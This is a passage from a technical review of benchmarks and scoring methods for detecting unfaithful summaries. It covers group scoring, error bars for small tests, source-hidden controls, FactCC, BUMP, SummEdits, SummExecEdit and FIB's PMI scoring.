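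Reversing every choice this model made would give a score of 78.75%, higher than any Georgian model achieved. The model evidently could tell the two kinds of summary apart fairly well, but it usually chose the wrong kind. It may have been judging order rather than faithfulness, though the same setting (eight layers, sentence-order training and dropout) scored 100% in Polish, which counts against a simple version of this hypothesis. Retraining the same models from different random starting points would show whether the direction of the preference is stable.

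### Getting all four pairings right

A stricter way to score the test is to give credit for a paragraph only if the model gets all four of its prompts right. Independent guesses would succeed with probability $(1/2)^4$, or 1/16. But a model that scores each summary separately doesn't make four independent guesses, because a summary keeps the same score whichever rival it faces. The scores put the four summaries in a single order, and the model gets every prompt right when the two faithful ones come top. There are six ways to choose two summaries out of four, so a random order succeeds with probability

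$$\frac{1}{\binom{4}{2}} = \frac{1}{6}$$

*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed this kind of group scoring for the Winograd Schema Challenge, the pronoun test that Chan and colleagues adapted. Its sentences come in twins. For example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large in one sentence and too small in the other, so "it" refers first to the trophy and then to the suitcase. A group's score is the lowest score of any item in it, so a model earns a point only by getting both twins right, and the score expected from guessing falls from 50% to 25%. On the original challenge, a trained model, RoBERTa-large, scored 89.7% on single sentences and 79.4% on twins. On Winogrande, a larger set, its score fell from 71.5% to 58.5%.

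*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a test of matching images with captions, has the same structure as the four summaries. Each item has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. In one example, the first caption puts a tree inside a shopping cart and the second puts the cart inside the tree. An item counts toward the group score only if the model scores both correct matches higher than both incorrect ones. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) gives the chance levels as 1/4 for choosing the right caption for both images and 1/6 for the group score. The best model that Thrush and colleagues tested had a group score of 14.5%, below chance, while people scored 85.5%.

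Group scoring would separate some strategies more clearly. A model that uses only topical fit gets 75% of single prompts right, but it completes a paragraph only when the plausible distractor happens to rank below both faithful summaries, which has a probability of 1/3. A model that uses only word overlap would complete no paragraphs if it always ranked the distractors above the reworded summary, but it would still score 100% if it always ranked the reworded summary higher, as in the oxygen example. Elazar and colleagues also note that group scoring doesn't help when a shortcut solves every item in the group.

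Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, object that group scores make models look worse than they are. For a group of $k$ images and $k$ captions, they prove that random scores succeed with probability

$$\frac{(k-1)!}{(2k-1)!}$$

which is 1/6 when $k = 2$. They propose a more lenient score that compares complete matchings. With two images and two captions, the model succeeds if the scores of the two correct matches add up to more than those of the two incorrect ones, and chance rises to 1/2. GPT-4.1's result on *Winoground* rose from 69.75% to 91.38% with this method, and that of a much smaller model, SigLIP-B16, from 10.25% to 67%.

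Their objection is weaker for summaries. The lenient score relies on each caption belonging to exactly one image, so a strong match in one pair can make up for a weak match in another. A model choosing between real candidate summaries has no such guarantee, so if it prefers a false summary to a true one, a good choice on another pair doesn't correct the mistake.

### How precise a score from 80 prompts can be

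Even a model with a fixed ability would score differently on another set of 80 prompts. The usual margin of error relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this method on simulated benchmarks where they knew each model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When a model scores 100%, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never errs.

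For a single model with independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. With $N$ questions, an observed share $\hat\theta$ of correct answers and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat\theta + \frac{z^2}{2N}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}} \;\pm\; \frac{\frac{z}{2N}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}}\sqrt{4N\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta) + z^2}$$

This gives about 60% to 80% for the 57 correct answers out of 80 in Georgian, and 95% to 100% for the 80 out of 80 in Polish.

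Both intervals are too narrow, because the prompts aren't independent. Four of them share each paragraph, and a model that misreads a paragraph may fail several at once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction for such clusters. For each cluster $c$, take the difference between each question's score and the average score, and let $d_c$ be the sum of those differences. With $n$ questions in all, the corrected standard error is approximately

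$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c d_c^2}$$

The result grows when questions in the same cluster tend to be right or wrong together, because their differences then add up instead of cancelling. Miller applied the correction to reading tests with several questions per passage. The standard error tripled on DROP but rose by only 10% on RACE-H.

The correction needs the result of every prompt, which Chan and colleagues did not publish, but we can estimate its size. At the extreme, if all four prompts for each paragraph succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 20 observations, and the Georgian interval would run from 49% to 86%, which includes chance. The clustering can't be quite that strong, because the number of successes, 57, isn't a multiple of four.

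A milder estimate relies on each summary keeping the same score throughout. If a model ranks four summaries at random, the six equally likely outcomes give it 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 or 4 correct answers. The variance of that count is 5/3, compared with 1 for four independent guesses, so 80 prompts carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. This makes the Georgian interval about 57% to 82%, and differences in difficulty between paragraphs could widen it further. For Polish, the lower limit falls from 95% to 84% if each paragraph counts as one observation.

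In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors still produced intervals that were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave reliable intervals at every test size.

The gap between languages is larger than these margins. The best common model scored 22.5 points higher in Vietnamese than in Georgian, with a rough 95% interval of 8 to 37 points after the same allowance for clustering. Comparisons between settings are much less certain. Raising the batch size from 128 to 256 improved the Georgian model with dropout by 5 points, or four prompts, but the margin of error is about 14 points even without allowing for clustering. Miller recommends comparing models question by question, which removes some of the variation due to question difficulty, but that again requires the individual results.

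Picking the best of the 14 settings adds uncertainty, because the highest scorer may have been partly lucky. If all 14 models were equally good and made unrelated errors, the highest scorer would look almost 9 points better than it was. That correction is probably too large here, because the models shared the same prompts and the researchers chose a setting for its average over three languages. For Georgian, the four shallow next-sentence models scored 62.5%, 71.25%, 72.5% and 76.25%. Their average of 70.6% is a safer summary, and it is close to the chosen model's score.

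### Taking the source away

A direct test for some shortcuts is to hide the source and measure how often the model still picks the faithful summary. The method comes from research on entailment. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone for ten entailment datasets. On six of them, it beat a program that always gave the most common answer. On SNLI, one of the largest, it scored 69%, compared with 34% for that baseline. On another dataset, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published system that read both the premise and the hypothesis (80.6%).

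Part of the explanation lies in how people write test items. For SNLI, workers saw an image caption and wrote one hypothesis that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gives an example about a woman selling bamboo sticks, where the contradiction is that she is "not taking money for any of her sticks". If writers often use "not" to make contradictions, a classifier can learn to associate the word with that label. Poliak and colleagues measure such clues with the share of a word's appearances that carry a given label:

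$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

A word for which this share is close to 1 gives the answer away, whatever the premise says.

Poliak and colleagues also describe a case closer to the summary prompts. In the Story Cloze task, a model reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. An earlier team got the best result at the time by ignoring the story and classifying the endings by their writing style.

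Items that language models write have similar problems. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained a BERT classifier on SNLI hypotheses and tested it on hypotheses written by GPT-4. The classifier scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on SNLI itself. For the 80 prompts, ChatGPT drafted the faithful summaries and people then inserted the false words, so a model might detect where a person had edited ChatGPT's prose.

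*Falsesum* (2022), which presents a method for generating unfaithful summaries, trained classifiers to recognise unfaithful summaries without the source. It used three datasets, on which always giving the most common answer scores between 50% and 54%. The strongest classifier scored 82% on FactCC, whose unfaithful sentences come from fixed editing rules such as swapping names. It scored 78% on DocNLI, where a language model replaced words and sentences, and 69% on the set that *Falsesum* generated. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses this control, training a model on the hypothesis alone as part of an attempt to make entailment systems less dependent on clues in the hypothesis.

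These classifiers learned from thousands of labelled examples, whereas the encoders of Chan and colleagues had no training on the task. They could not have learned clues peculiar to the test, but they could have brought a general preference for natural-sounding text. The matching control would score each summary $s$ with and without the paragraph $p$ and compare the model's choices. The difference

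$$\log P(s \mid p) - \log P(s)$$

measures how much the paragraph raises the probability of the summary, and choosing the summary with the larger difference removes much of the advantage of a fluent sentence. For BERT-type models, the pseudo-log-likelihood could stand in for both terms.

If the Polish models still scored 100% without the paragraphs, their original scores would be no evidence that they can judge faithfulness. If they fell to 50%, fluency and world knowledge could not explain the original scores, but word overlap and topical fit still could, since both depend on the source. Testing for overlap requires the separate count described above. Scores can also fall between these extremes. When Elazar and colleagues cut the Winograd sentences down to fragments such as "because it is too large", RoBERTa-large still chose correctly 64.9% of the time, although the fragments contain too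 little information for a person to answer.

A tester can also build the control into the items, as *Winoground* does by making each caption right for one image and wrong for the other. For summaries, one source could describe microbes that take in carbon dioxide and release methane, and a second could describe microbes that take in methane and release carbon dioxide. Both kinds exist, so world knowledge would not help. The summaries of the two sources could use exactly the same words in a different order, so single-word overlap and topical fit would not favor either one. A model that always preferred the same summary would get one source right and the other wrong.

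## Summaries edited to contain one error

A tester can remove many shortcuts by changing only one fact in a faithful summary. The two versions then share their topic, their order of points and nearly all their words, so if a model scores them differently, the changed words must be the reason. Some shortcuts remain, because the new word may not occur in the source, which lowers word overlap, or it may make the sentence false or odd whatever the source says. How often that happens depends on who or what makes the change.

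### Corruption by rule

The cheapest editor is a short program. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, wanted about a million labelled examples to train an evaluator called FactCC, far more than they could pay people to label. Their program makes the examples out of news articles in four steps:

1. Pick a sentence of the article at random. It counts as a faithful one-sentence summary, because the article contains it.
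2. Translate the sentence into another language and back into English, which gives another faithful version with slightly different wording.
3. Apply each corrupting rule to each faithful version to get unfaithful ones.
4. Double or delete a few random words in all the versions, so that the evaluator learns not to mistake clumsy writing for a factual error.

| Rule | What the program does | Example |
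|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Replaces a person, place or institution with another from the article | "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux" |
| Number swap | Replaces a date or number with another from the article | "$12.6million" becomes "$3.45million" |
| Pronoun swap | Replaces a pronoun with another of the same grammatical kind | "his estranged wife" becomes "your estranged wife" |
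| Negation | Adds or removes "not" after an auxiliary verb | "Snow was predicted" becomes "Snow wasn't predicted" |

Entity and number swaps take the replacement from the article, so they produce intrinsic errors, which a count of shared words cannot detect. But the program ignores the meaning of the sentence. It puts people, places and institutions in one group, so one edited summary called a football coach Bordeaux, an error a reader can spot without the article. This may partly explain why the classifier in *Falsesum* that did not see the articles reached 82% on FactCC's examples.

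Training on artificial errors helped the model detect errors in real summaries. FactCC, a BERT model trained on the 1,003,355 examples, scored 74% balanced accuracy on 503 sentences from real summaries, compared with 52% for the same model trained on a standard entailment set. Most of FactCC's remaining mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people notice easily but are hard to write as a rule.

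Errors of this kind are too easy to make a good test. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) tried a range of evaluators on 150 hand-picked items from the artificial data, 125 of them unfaithful. An entailment evaluator called SummaC reached 96.8% balanced accuracy, a question-answering evaluator called QAFactEval reached 93.6%, and GPT-4 with a plain prompt reached 91.3%. On harder edits that the team later collected, SummaC scored 58.8% and QAFactEval 65.7%. The team suspected that both evaluators had over-specialised in the quirks of simple errors.

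Laban and colleagues also asked sixteen language models to explain what was wrong with the summaries they rejected. Only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Bard gave a correct explanation more than half the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts were 5 to 10 points more accurate than Claude 1.3's, but it gave only about half as many correct explanations. A model can evidently reject an unfaithful summary without having found its one error.

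### BUMP: people write the errors

For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, to edit summaries. Workers read a CNN or Daily Mail article with its published summary, then changed the summary as little as possible to introduce exactly one error. This produced 889 pairs of original and edited summaries. For 693 pairs, the researchers told the worker which type of error to introduce. For the other 196, which come from a separate hundred articles, workers could introduce any error.

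| Error type | What the edit gets wrong | Prescribed | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic predicate | What happened, using material from the article | 116 | 17 |
| Extrinsic predicate | What happened, using outside material | 76 | 28 |
| Intrinsic entity | Who or what was involved, using material from the article | 128 | 28 |
| Extrinsic entity | Who or what was involved, using outside material | 115 | 62 |
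| Intrinsic circumstance | Time, duration or place, using material from the article | 82 | 22 |
| Extrinsic circumstance | Time, duration or place, using outside material | 78 | 33 |
| Coreference | What a pronoun or similar word refers to | 98 | 1 |
| Other | | 0 | 5 |

These counts reflect the researchers' check of every edit, which changed the label of 16% of the prescribed edits. Workers who could choose the type of error wrote 123 extrinsic errors and 67 intrinsic ones, so a test set that leaves the choice to its writers will lean towards extrinsic errors, which bring in words from outside the source.

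One pair comes from an article about Aaron Cresswell, a West Ham defender whom Manchester City and Chelsea wanted to sign. The published summary ends: "Both clubs are mindful of boosting their quota of homegrown players." The worker changed "homegrown" to "foreign". This is an extrinsic entity error, and the edited sentence is plausible on its own, since a football club could well have a quota of foreign players. To reject it, a model has to connect it with the article's statement that Premier League squads must include eight homegrown players. Two of the evaluators that Ma and colleagues tested, QuestEval and CoCo, scored the false version lower than the true one, but FactCC did not.

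### Ranking a pair and judging one summary

Ma and colleagues measured the evaluators in two ways. Let $f_i$ be the score that an evaluator gives to the faithful summary in pair $i$, and $u_i$ its score for the unfaithful one. With $N$ pairs,

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } u_i < f_i}{N}$$

$$\text{ROC AUC} = \frac{\text{number of combinations } (i,j) \text{ with } f_i > u_j}{N^2}$$

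where a tie counts as half in the ROC AUC and as a failure in the consistency. Consistency compares each unfaithful summary only with its own partner. ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) compares it with the faithful summaries of all the other articles too. It reaches 100% only if a single threshold separates every faithful summary from every unfaithful one, and random scores give about 50%.

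Some invented scores show how far the measures can diverge.

| | Evaluator A: faithful / unfaithful | Evaluator B: faithful / unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| Article 2 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.80 / 0.20 |
| Article 3 | 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| Consistency | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| ROC AUC | 6 of 9 (67%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |

Evaluator A ranks every pair correctly, but its scores depend mostly on which article is being summarized, so any single threshold misjudges at least two of the six summaries. Evaluator B ranks one pair incorrectly, but a threshold of 0.7 misjudges only one summary. If A's scores keep descending in the same pattern as we add articles, its ROC AUC with $N$ articles is $(N+1)/(2N)$, which approaches 50% as $N$ grows, while its consistency stays at 100%.

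Several real evaluators behave much like A. These are the results on the 693 prescribed pairs, in percent:

| Evaluator | What it measures | Consistency | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | Probability of the summary, given the article | 91.9 | 60.1 |
| CoCo | Change in that probability when relevant parts of the article are missing | 90.8 | 56.4 |
| QAFactEval | Agreement between answers from the article and the summary | 84.0 | 71.5 |
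| ROUGE-2 | Share of the summary's word pairs that occur in the article | 67.2 | 53.2 |
| Q² | Agreement between answers from the article and the summary | 65.7 | 64.2 |
| FactCC | Resemblance to the rule-made errors it learned from | 59.5 | 57.2 |

BARTScore led on consistency but was much worse than QAFactEval at separating faithful from unfaithful summaries across the whole collection, probably because a summary's probability depends on its length, the names it contains and how predictable its wording is. These effects nearly cancel out between two versions of one summary, but not between summaries of different articles. CoCo resembles the control from the previous section, which compares a summary's probability with and without the source. Judging by CoCo's ROC AUC of 56.4%, removing part of the source did not make the scores comparable across articles.

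The experiment by Chan and colleagues measures consistency. A model that chose the faithful summary in all 80 Polish prompts could still, like evaluator A, have no threshold for judging a summary shown alone. This matters less for reranking, the use Chan and colleagues intend, because a reranker only compares summaries of the same source. A program that warns readers about a single summary, however, needs a high ROC AUC.

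Both measures have weaknesses on this test. Q²'s low consistency may partly reflect ties, since a question-answering evaluator can give both versions the same score if none of its questions cover the changed word. Some of the published summaries also probably contained errors before editing, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Consistency still works in these cases because the edited version has one more error than the original, but ROC AUC counts every published summary as faithful and so penalises an evaluator for correctly giving a flawed one a low score.

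All twelve evaluators in the study had lower consistency on intrinsic errors than on extrinsic ones when tested on the prescribed pairs. The gap was small for BARTScore (92.3% on intrinsic errors and 93.3% on extrinsic ones) and much larger for ROUGE-2 (57.1% and 77.7%), as one would expect of a word count that detects little besides words brought in from outside. The difference is smaller when measured by ROC AUC, and three evaluators (BARTScore, FactCC and DAE) did slightly better on intrinsic errors by that measure.

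An extrinsic error can still be subtle. One article describes thieves who entered a vault through an elevator shaft shared by several businesses, and the published summary mentions the building's "communal elevator shaft". A worker told which type of error to make changed the elevator shaft to a staircase, and nine of the twelve evaluators scored the result lower than the original. A worker who could choose the type of error changed "communal" to "private", and only four evaluators scored that version lower. To notice that "private" contradicts the article, a reader has to infer that a shared shaft is not private.

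### Language models write the errors

Human editors are slow and expensive, so later teams used language models instead. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) had ChatGPT write unfaithful summaries from scratch. *SUMMEDITS* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) had it make small edits to verified summaries, then paid people to label the results. *SummExecEdit* (Thorat, Laban and Wu, 2024) required the model to specify the exact words to replace. Agreement between labellers is reported as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

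| Test | Summaries | Agreement | People | Best model in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, summarisation part | 10,000 unfaithful, each with a faithful partner | No human labels | No score | ChatGPT, 58.5% |
| SummEdits | 6,348, of which 37% faithful | 0.92 | 90.9% | GPT-4, 82.4% |
| SummExecEdit | 4,241, of which half faithful | 0.76 in a pilot | No score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 73.7% |

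Models from 2023 and 2024 achieved all three best scores, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current model would score. How the teams built the items still matters, because it determines what a high score would mean.

#### HaluEval

The faithful summaries in HaluEval came with the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT each article, its faithful summary, and instructions for three kinds of error: true information that the article does not support, invented information, and contradictions of the article. ChatGPT wrote two unfaithful summaries of each article, one after receiving all the instructions at once and one after receiving them step by step in a conversation. Li and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to choose the better of the two and kept that one, reasoning that a more convincing falsehood is harder to detect.

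These unfaithful summaries differ from the faithful ones by more than a single error. In the example that Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT to imitate, the faithful summary reports advice to owners of exotic pets, while the unfaithful one says that a neglected chameleon "found in a Cardiff park" had been put down. The two share some words but differ in structure and report different parts of the story. The supposedly faithful summary also mentions Cardiff Bay, although the article, as printed in the prompt, doesn't mention Cardiff, which suggests that the labels may be unreliable.

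Li and colleagues showed each model either the faithful or the unfaithful summary of an article, chosen at random, and asked whether it contained unsupported or false information. When they also gave ChatGPT the faithful summary for contrast, its accuracy fell from 58.5% to 49.5%. They suggest that the two summaries were so similar that they confused the model. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Luo and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT detected errors more easily when it could compare two nearly identical sentences. Perhaps the summaries in HaluEval are not similar enough, since a comparison only reveals the error if little else differs. The published breakdown of ChatGPT's failures lists 3,106 failures on unsupported but true information in a collection with 2,614 such summaries, so it can't be used to settle the question.

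Authorship is also a problem. Every faithful summary comes from a news site and every unfaithful one from ChatGPT, so a classifier could score well by recognising ChatGPT's style. A recent result suggests that the two groups differ in ways unrelated to the facts. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) tested low-compute evaluators on HaluEval, including BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. BERTScore can fall below chance on the summaries, possibly because ChatGPT's unfaithful summaries tend to resemble the article more closely than the published ones do.

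*BenHalluEval* (Adib, Sani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to Bengali. It combines 3,000 unfaithful summaries of health questions, written by GPT-5.4, with 1,000 faithful ones that came with the data, so it has the same authorship problem. It reports errors on faithful and unfaithful summaries separately, which is useful because either rate alone can mislead. Mistral-nemo-12B missed only 9.9% of the unfaithful summaries but also rejected 70.5% of the faithful ones. TigerLLM-9B, a model specialised in Bengali, wrongly rejected 4.8% of the faithful summaries and missed 47.5% of the unfaithful ones. Qwen2.5-32B did best, with error rates of 4.7% and 10.7%, or a balanced accuracy of 92.3%. All the models tested are older than GPT-5.4.

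#### SummEdits

The labels in SummEdits are cheap because the expensive reading happens only once per source. The procedure has three steps:

1. An annotator reads a document with a short summary, called the seed, and discards the seed if it contains any error or is badly written. Only 58% of the seeds passed.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo produces many slightly different versions of the seed. Some edits change the facts and some do not.
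3. The same annotator, who now knows the document, labels each version as faithful, unfaithful or borderline. Laban and colleagues then drop the borderline cases, about 6% of the total.

The documents cover ten areas, including news, podcasts, US bills, scenes from Shakespeare and sales calls. Adding an area cost about $300, compared with an estimated $6,000 under an older method in which annotators read a document from scratch for every summary. Dropping the borderline cases raised agreement from a kappa of 0.82 to 0.92.

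One seed summary describes a method for expanding a training set, which improves image-generating models when data is "limited and diverse". A faithful edit changes "novel" to "new" and "boosts" to "improves", and an unfaithful one changes "limited" to "abundant". GPT-3.5 Turbo made both kinds of edit, so authorship doesn't distinguish them. The amount of editing doesn't either, since faithful versions have on average 3.6 new words and 3.7 deletions, and unfaithful versions have 3.6 and 3.4. But anyone who knows the field will suspect that expanding a training set is most useful when data is scarce, and could reject "abundant" without seeing the source.

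GPT-4 scored 8.5 points below people, and Laban and colleagues conclude that models were not yet proficient at reasoning about facts. But the comparison favours the people, who had read and approved the seed summary before they judged its variants. When Laban and colleagues added the seed to the end of the document, GPT-4's score rose to 88.9%, two points below the human estimate. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from people knowing which parts of the document to check.

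Although the edits are meant to be small, many of the unfaithful summaries contain several errors. One version of a Shakespeare summary changes an alliance with the Volscians that endangers Rome into an alliance with the Romans that endangers the Volscians. Laban and colleagues sorted the unfaithful summaries by how many of four kinds of edit they contain (changed entities, antonyms, invented facts and negations). GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 81.0% on summaries with one kind to 94.3% on those with all four, and the average across all the evaluators rose from 59.2% to 74.1%. A model needs to find only one error to reject a summary, so a test with several errors per summary overstates how well the model would detect a single error.

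The set also contains less evidence than its number of items suggests, because many items come from the same seed. If each area began with about 40 documents, as most did, about 230 seeds passed the check and each yielded around 27 items. This clustering widens the margin of error, as it does in Chan and colleagues' test, which has four prompts per paragraph.

#### SummExecEdit

Thorat and colleagues wanted to prevent multiple and trivial edits. They asked a model for a string of text that occurs in the seed summary, a replacement for it, and an explanation of the error. A program then made the replacement, so the rest of the summary could not change. They also told the model not to make obvious edits, such as antonyms, negations and random changes to names, dates or numbers.

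In a pilot with about 100 summaries, two of the researchers judged edits made this way and edits for which the model had rewritten the whole summary. They checked whether each edit was confined to one element, made the summary unfaithful, and introduced a subtle error. With GPT-4 Turbo, 46% of the replacements passed all three checks, compared with 23% of the rewrites. With Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 49% and 32%. Naming the text to be replaced made the errors subtler, but the rewrites were slightly more likely to stay confined to one element.

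For the full set, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus each proposed six edits per summary, and GPT-4 Turbo removed the trivial ones, leaving 2,121 unfaithful summaries. Thorat and colleagues report no human check of this set, so some labels may be wrong. Among the confined edits in the pilot, about 6% of GPT-4 Turbo's and 8% of Claude 3 Opus's failed the check for unfaithfulness. At those rates, roughly 140 to 170 of the 2,121 summaries would be faithful. The researchers did read the 60 unfaithful summaries that every model had accepted, and described them as containing unsupported details, faulty inferences or slight shifts of meaning.

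Half the summaries in the set are faithful, so one can also work out from the published scores how often each model accepted a faithful summary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had nearly the same accuracy, 73.7% and 73.3%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught only 54% of the errors and accepted about 94% of the faithful summaries, while GPT-4o caught 73% and accepted about 74%. Llama 3.1 8B caught the most errors, 87%, by rejecting nearly every summary, and accepted only about 20% of the faithful ones. The models also had trouble explaining the errors, as they had with FactCC's. Claude 3 Opus did best at both catching an error and explaining it properly, but managed this in only about half the cases.

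The 2,120 faithful summaries come from SummEdits. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the faithful edits, often by replacing words throughout the summary with synonyms. In one, "a potential client" became "a possible customer" and "plans" became "options". GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote the unfaithful edits, each of which replaces a single stretch of an otherwise unchanged summary. Authorship could therefore reveal which summaries are faithful here too, and a classifier trained on part of the set might well learn to equate scattered synonyms with faithfulness.

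The models in the study had no such training, so they could not have learned from it which style went with which label. A general preference for smooth, untouched prose would have lowered their scores, because that prose is mostly in the unfaithful summaries. Authorship therefore probably didn't inflate the published scores and may even have lowered them. It is a more serious risk for anyone who uses the set to train an evaluator. A simple remedy is to have the same two models reword one stretch of each seed without changing its meaning, and to have people check the results.

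#### Newer models

No score for a leading 2026 model on BUMP, SummEdits or SummExecEdit seems to have appeared by December 2026, but work on small evaluators continues. *PrefixNLI* (2025) cuts summaries off partway and tests whether an evaluator can detect an error in the part that remains. Its best evaluator, with under a billion parameters, had an F1 score of 78.1 on items from SummEdits and 47.6 on items from RAGTruth, a collection of errors that models actually made. F1 combines the share of unfaithful items that an evaluator flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and it is not comparable with balanced accuracy.

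The nearest evidence about a 2026 model comes from a different task. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) asked models to find the wrong words in newspaper text. The best F1 for locating words that the researchers had deliberately replaced was 52%. GPT-5.4, the strongest model they tested, had an F1 of 16.9% on 147 errors that newspapers had printed and later corrected. Finding such errors often takes background knowledge that a summary test supplies in the source, so GPT-5.4 would probably do much better on SummEdits. But the result is a reason not to assume that newer models find all single-word errors, particularly when they haven't been told there is one.

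## Which of two summaries a language model prefers

Some tests compare the scores a model gives to two summaries instead of asking it for a verdict. The model "prefers" the summary with the higher score. This works on models that can't follow instructions, such as the encoders that Chan and colleagues trained, and it avoids the problem of models that accept or reject nearly everything. But the score can depend on many things besides faithfulness.

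### Ranking by entailment

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) scored summaries with entailment models, which estimate the probability that one sentence follows from another. They collected 373 items, each with a sentence from a CNN or Daily Mail article and two summary sentences about the same content, one correct and one incorrect. A summarisation system had written both summary sentences, so the errors are real machine errors. An entailment model got an item wrong if it gave the incorrect sentence at least as high a probability as the correct one.

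They also tried the task that Chan and colleagues later proposed but did not test, which is reranking whole summaries. For 107 articles they had five candidate summaries, at least one of them correct and at least one incorrect. Each entailment model scored a summary $S$ with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$ against an article $D$ by

$$\sigma(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j)$$

where $N(d, s_j)$ is the probability that the article sentence $d$ implies the summary sentence $s_j$. The candidate with the highest score came first.

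| Ranked by | Sentence pairs in the wrong order | Articles with an incorrect summary in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| DA | 42.6% | 51.4% |
| InferSent | 41.3% | 38.3% |
| SSE | 37.3% | 45.8% |
| BERT | 35.9% | 28.0% |
| ESIM | 32.4% | 39.3% |
| The summarisation system itself | | 42.1% |
| People | 16.1% | |

The two columns rank the models differently. ESIM did best on the sentence pairs but was only slightly better than the summarisation system at putting a correct summary first, while BERT, second on the pairs, was by far the best reranker. On a further 100 articles, reranking with ESIM raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%, a difference of three articles that may be chance but is certainly no improvement. The averaging in the formula may be part of the reason, because one false sentence in a summary of four can lower the score by at most 0.25.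 A good score on pairs was a poor guide to a model's usefulness as a reranker, which matters for Chan and colleagues' proposal.

In one example of the entailment models' errors, the source says that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. The incorrect summary sentence says the home "was built for inspection". All five models gave this sentence a probability of at least 96%, and only BERT gave the correct sentence a higher probability. Every word of both sentences occurs in the source, so word overlap can't distinguish them either.

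### FIB and its scoring rule

Tam and colleagues applied the same idea to generative models and whole summaries. Their test, the Factual Inconsistency Benchmark or FIB, has two parts:

- **XSum** has 3,124 pairs from 500 BBC articles. The unfaithful summaries come from seven systems that write new sentences.
- **CNN/DM** has 457 pairs from 96 CNN and Daily Mail articles. The unfaithful summaries come from 15 systems that copy sentences or parts of sentences from the article.

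The faithful summary in each pair is based on the one published with the article. Two annotators checked each published summary, and the researchers edited about 90% of them for XSum and 30% for CNN/DM, usually to remove details that the article did not contain.

The 23 models tested have 1 billion to 176 billion parameters, and all date from 2022 or earlier. The best known is BLOOM, an open model whose largest version has 176 billion parameters.

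Tam and colleagues compared four ways of scoring a summary. The simplest is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the summary's tokens as it reads them in order after the article. Like the pseudo-log-likelihood for encoders, it favours short summaries and common phrases. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for length. Subtracting the log-likelihood that the summary has without the article corrects for common phrasing, and the result is called the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. The default score in FIB makes both corrections. For a summary $s$ with $T$ tokens and an article $d$, it is

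$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log P(s_t \mid d, s_{<t}) - \log P(s_t \mid s_{<t})\Big]$$

where $s_{<t}$ stands for the summary's tokens before position $t$. (Tam and colleagues print the logarithm in front of the sum, which must be a slip, since they describe log-likelihoods averaged over tokens.) The subtraction is the same control as hiding the source.

Suppose an article reports that nobody won a prize this year. The table compares two very short summaries of it. The log-probabilities are invented and use base 2, and each word counts as one token.

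| | "Prize goes unclaimed again" | "Winner announced today" |
|---|---|---|
| With the article, word by word | −2, −3, −2, −3 | −2, −2, −2 |
| Total | −10 | −6 |
| Average | −2.5 | −2 |
| Without the article, word by word | −6, −5, −8, −5 | −4, −3, −2 |
| Average | −6 | −3 |
| Average PMI | 3.5 | 1 |

The false summary has a much higher total log-likelihood than the faithful one, and still scores slightly higher after the correction for length. But it has a lower average PMI, because the article makes the false summary's words only about twice as probable ($2^1$), compared with about 11 times ($2^{3.5}$) for the faithful summary.

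BLOOM failed on a real item much like this one. The article reported that an African leadership prize had again gone without a winner, but BLOOM gave a higher score to the summary that said a winner had been named.

### What BLOOM preferred

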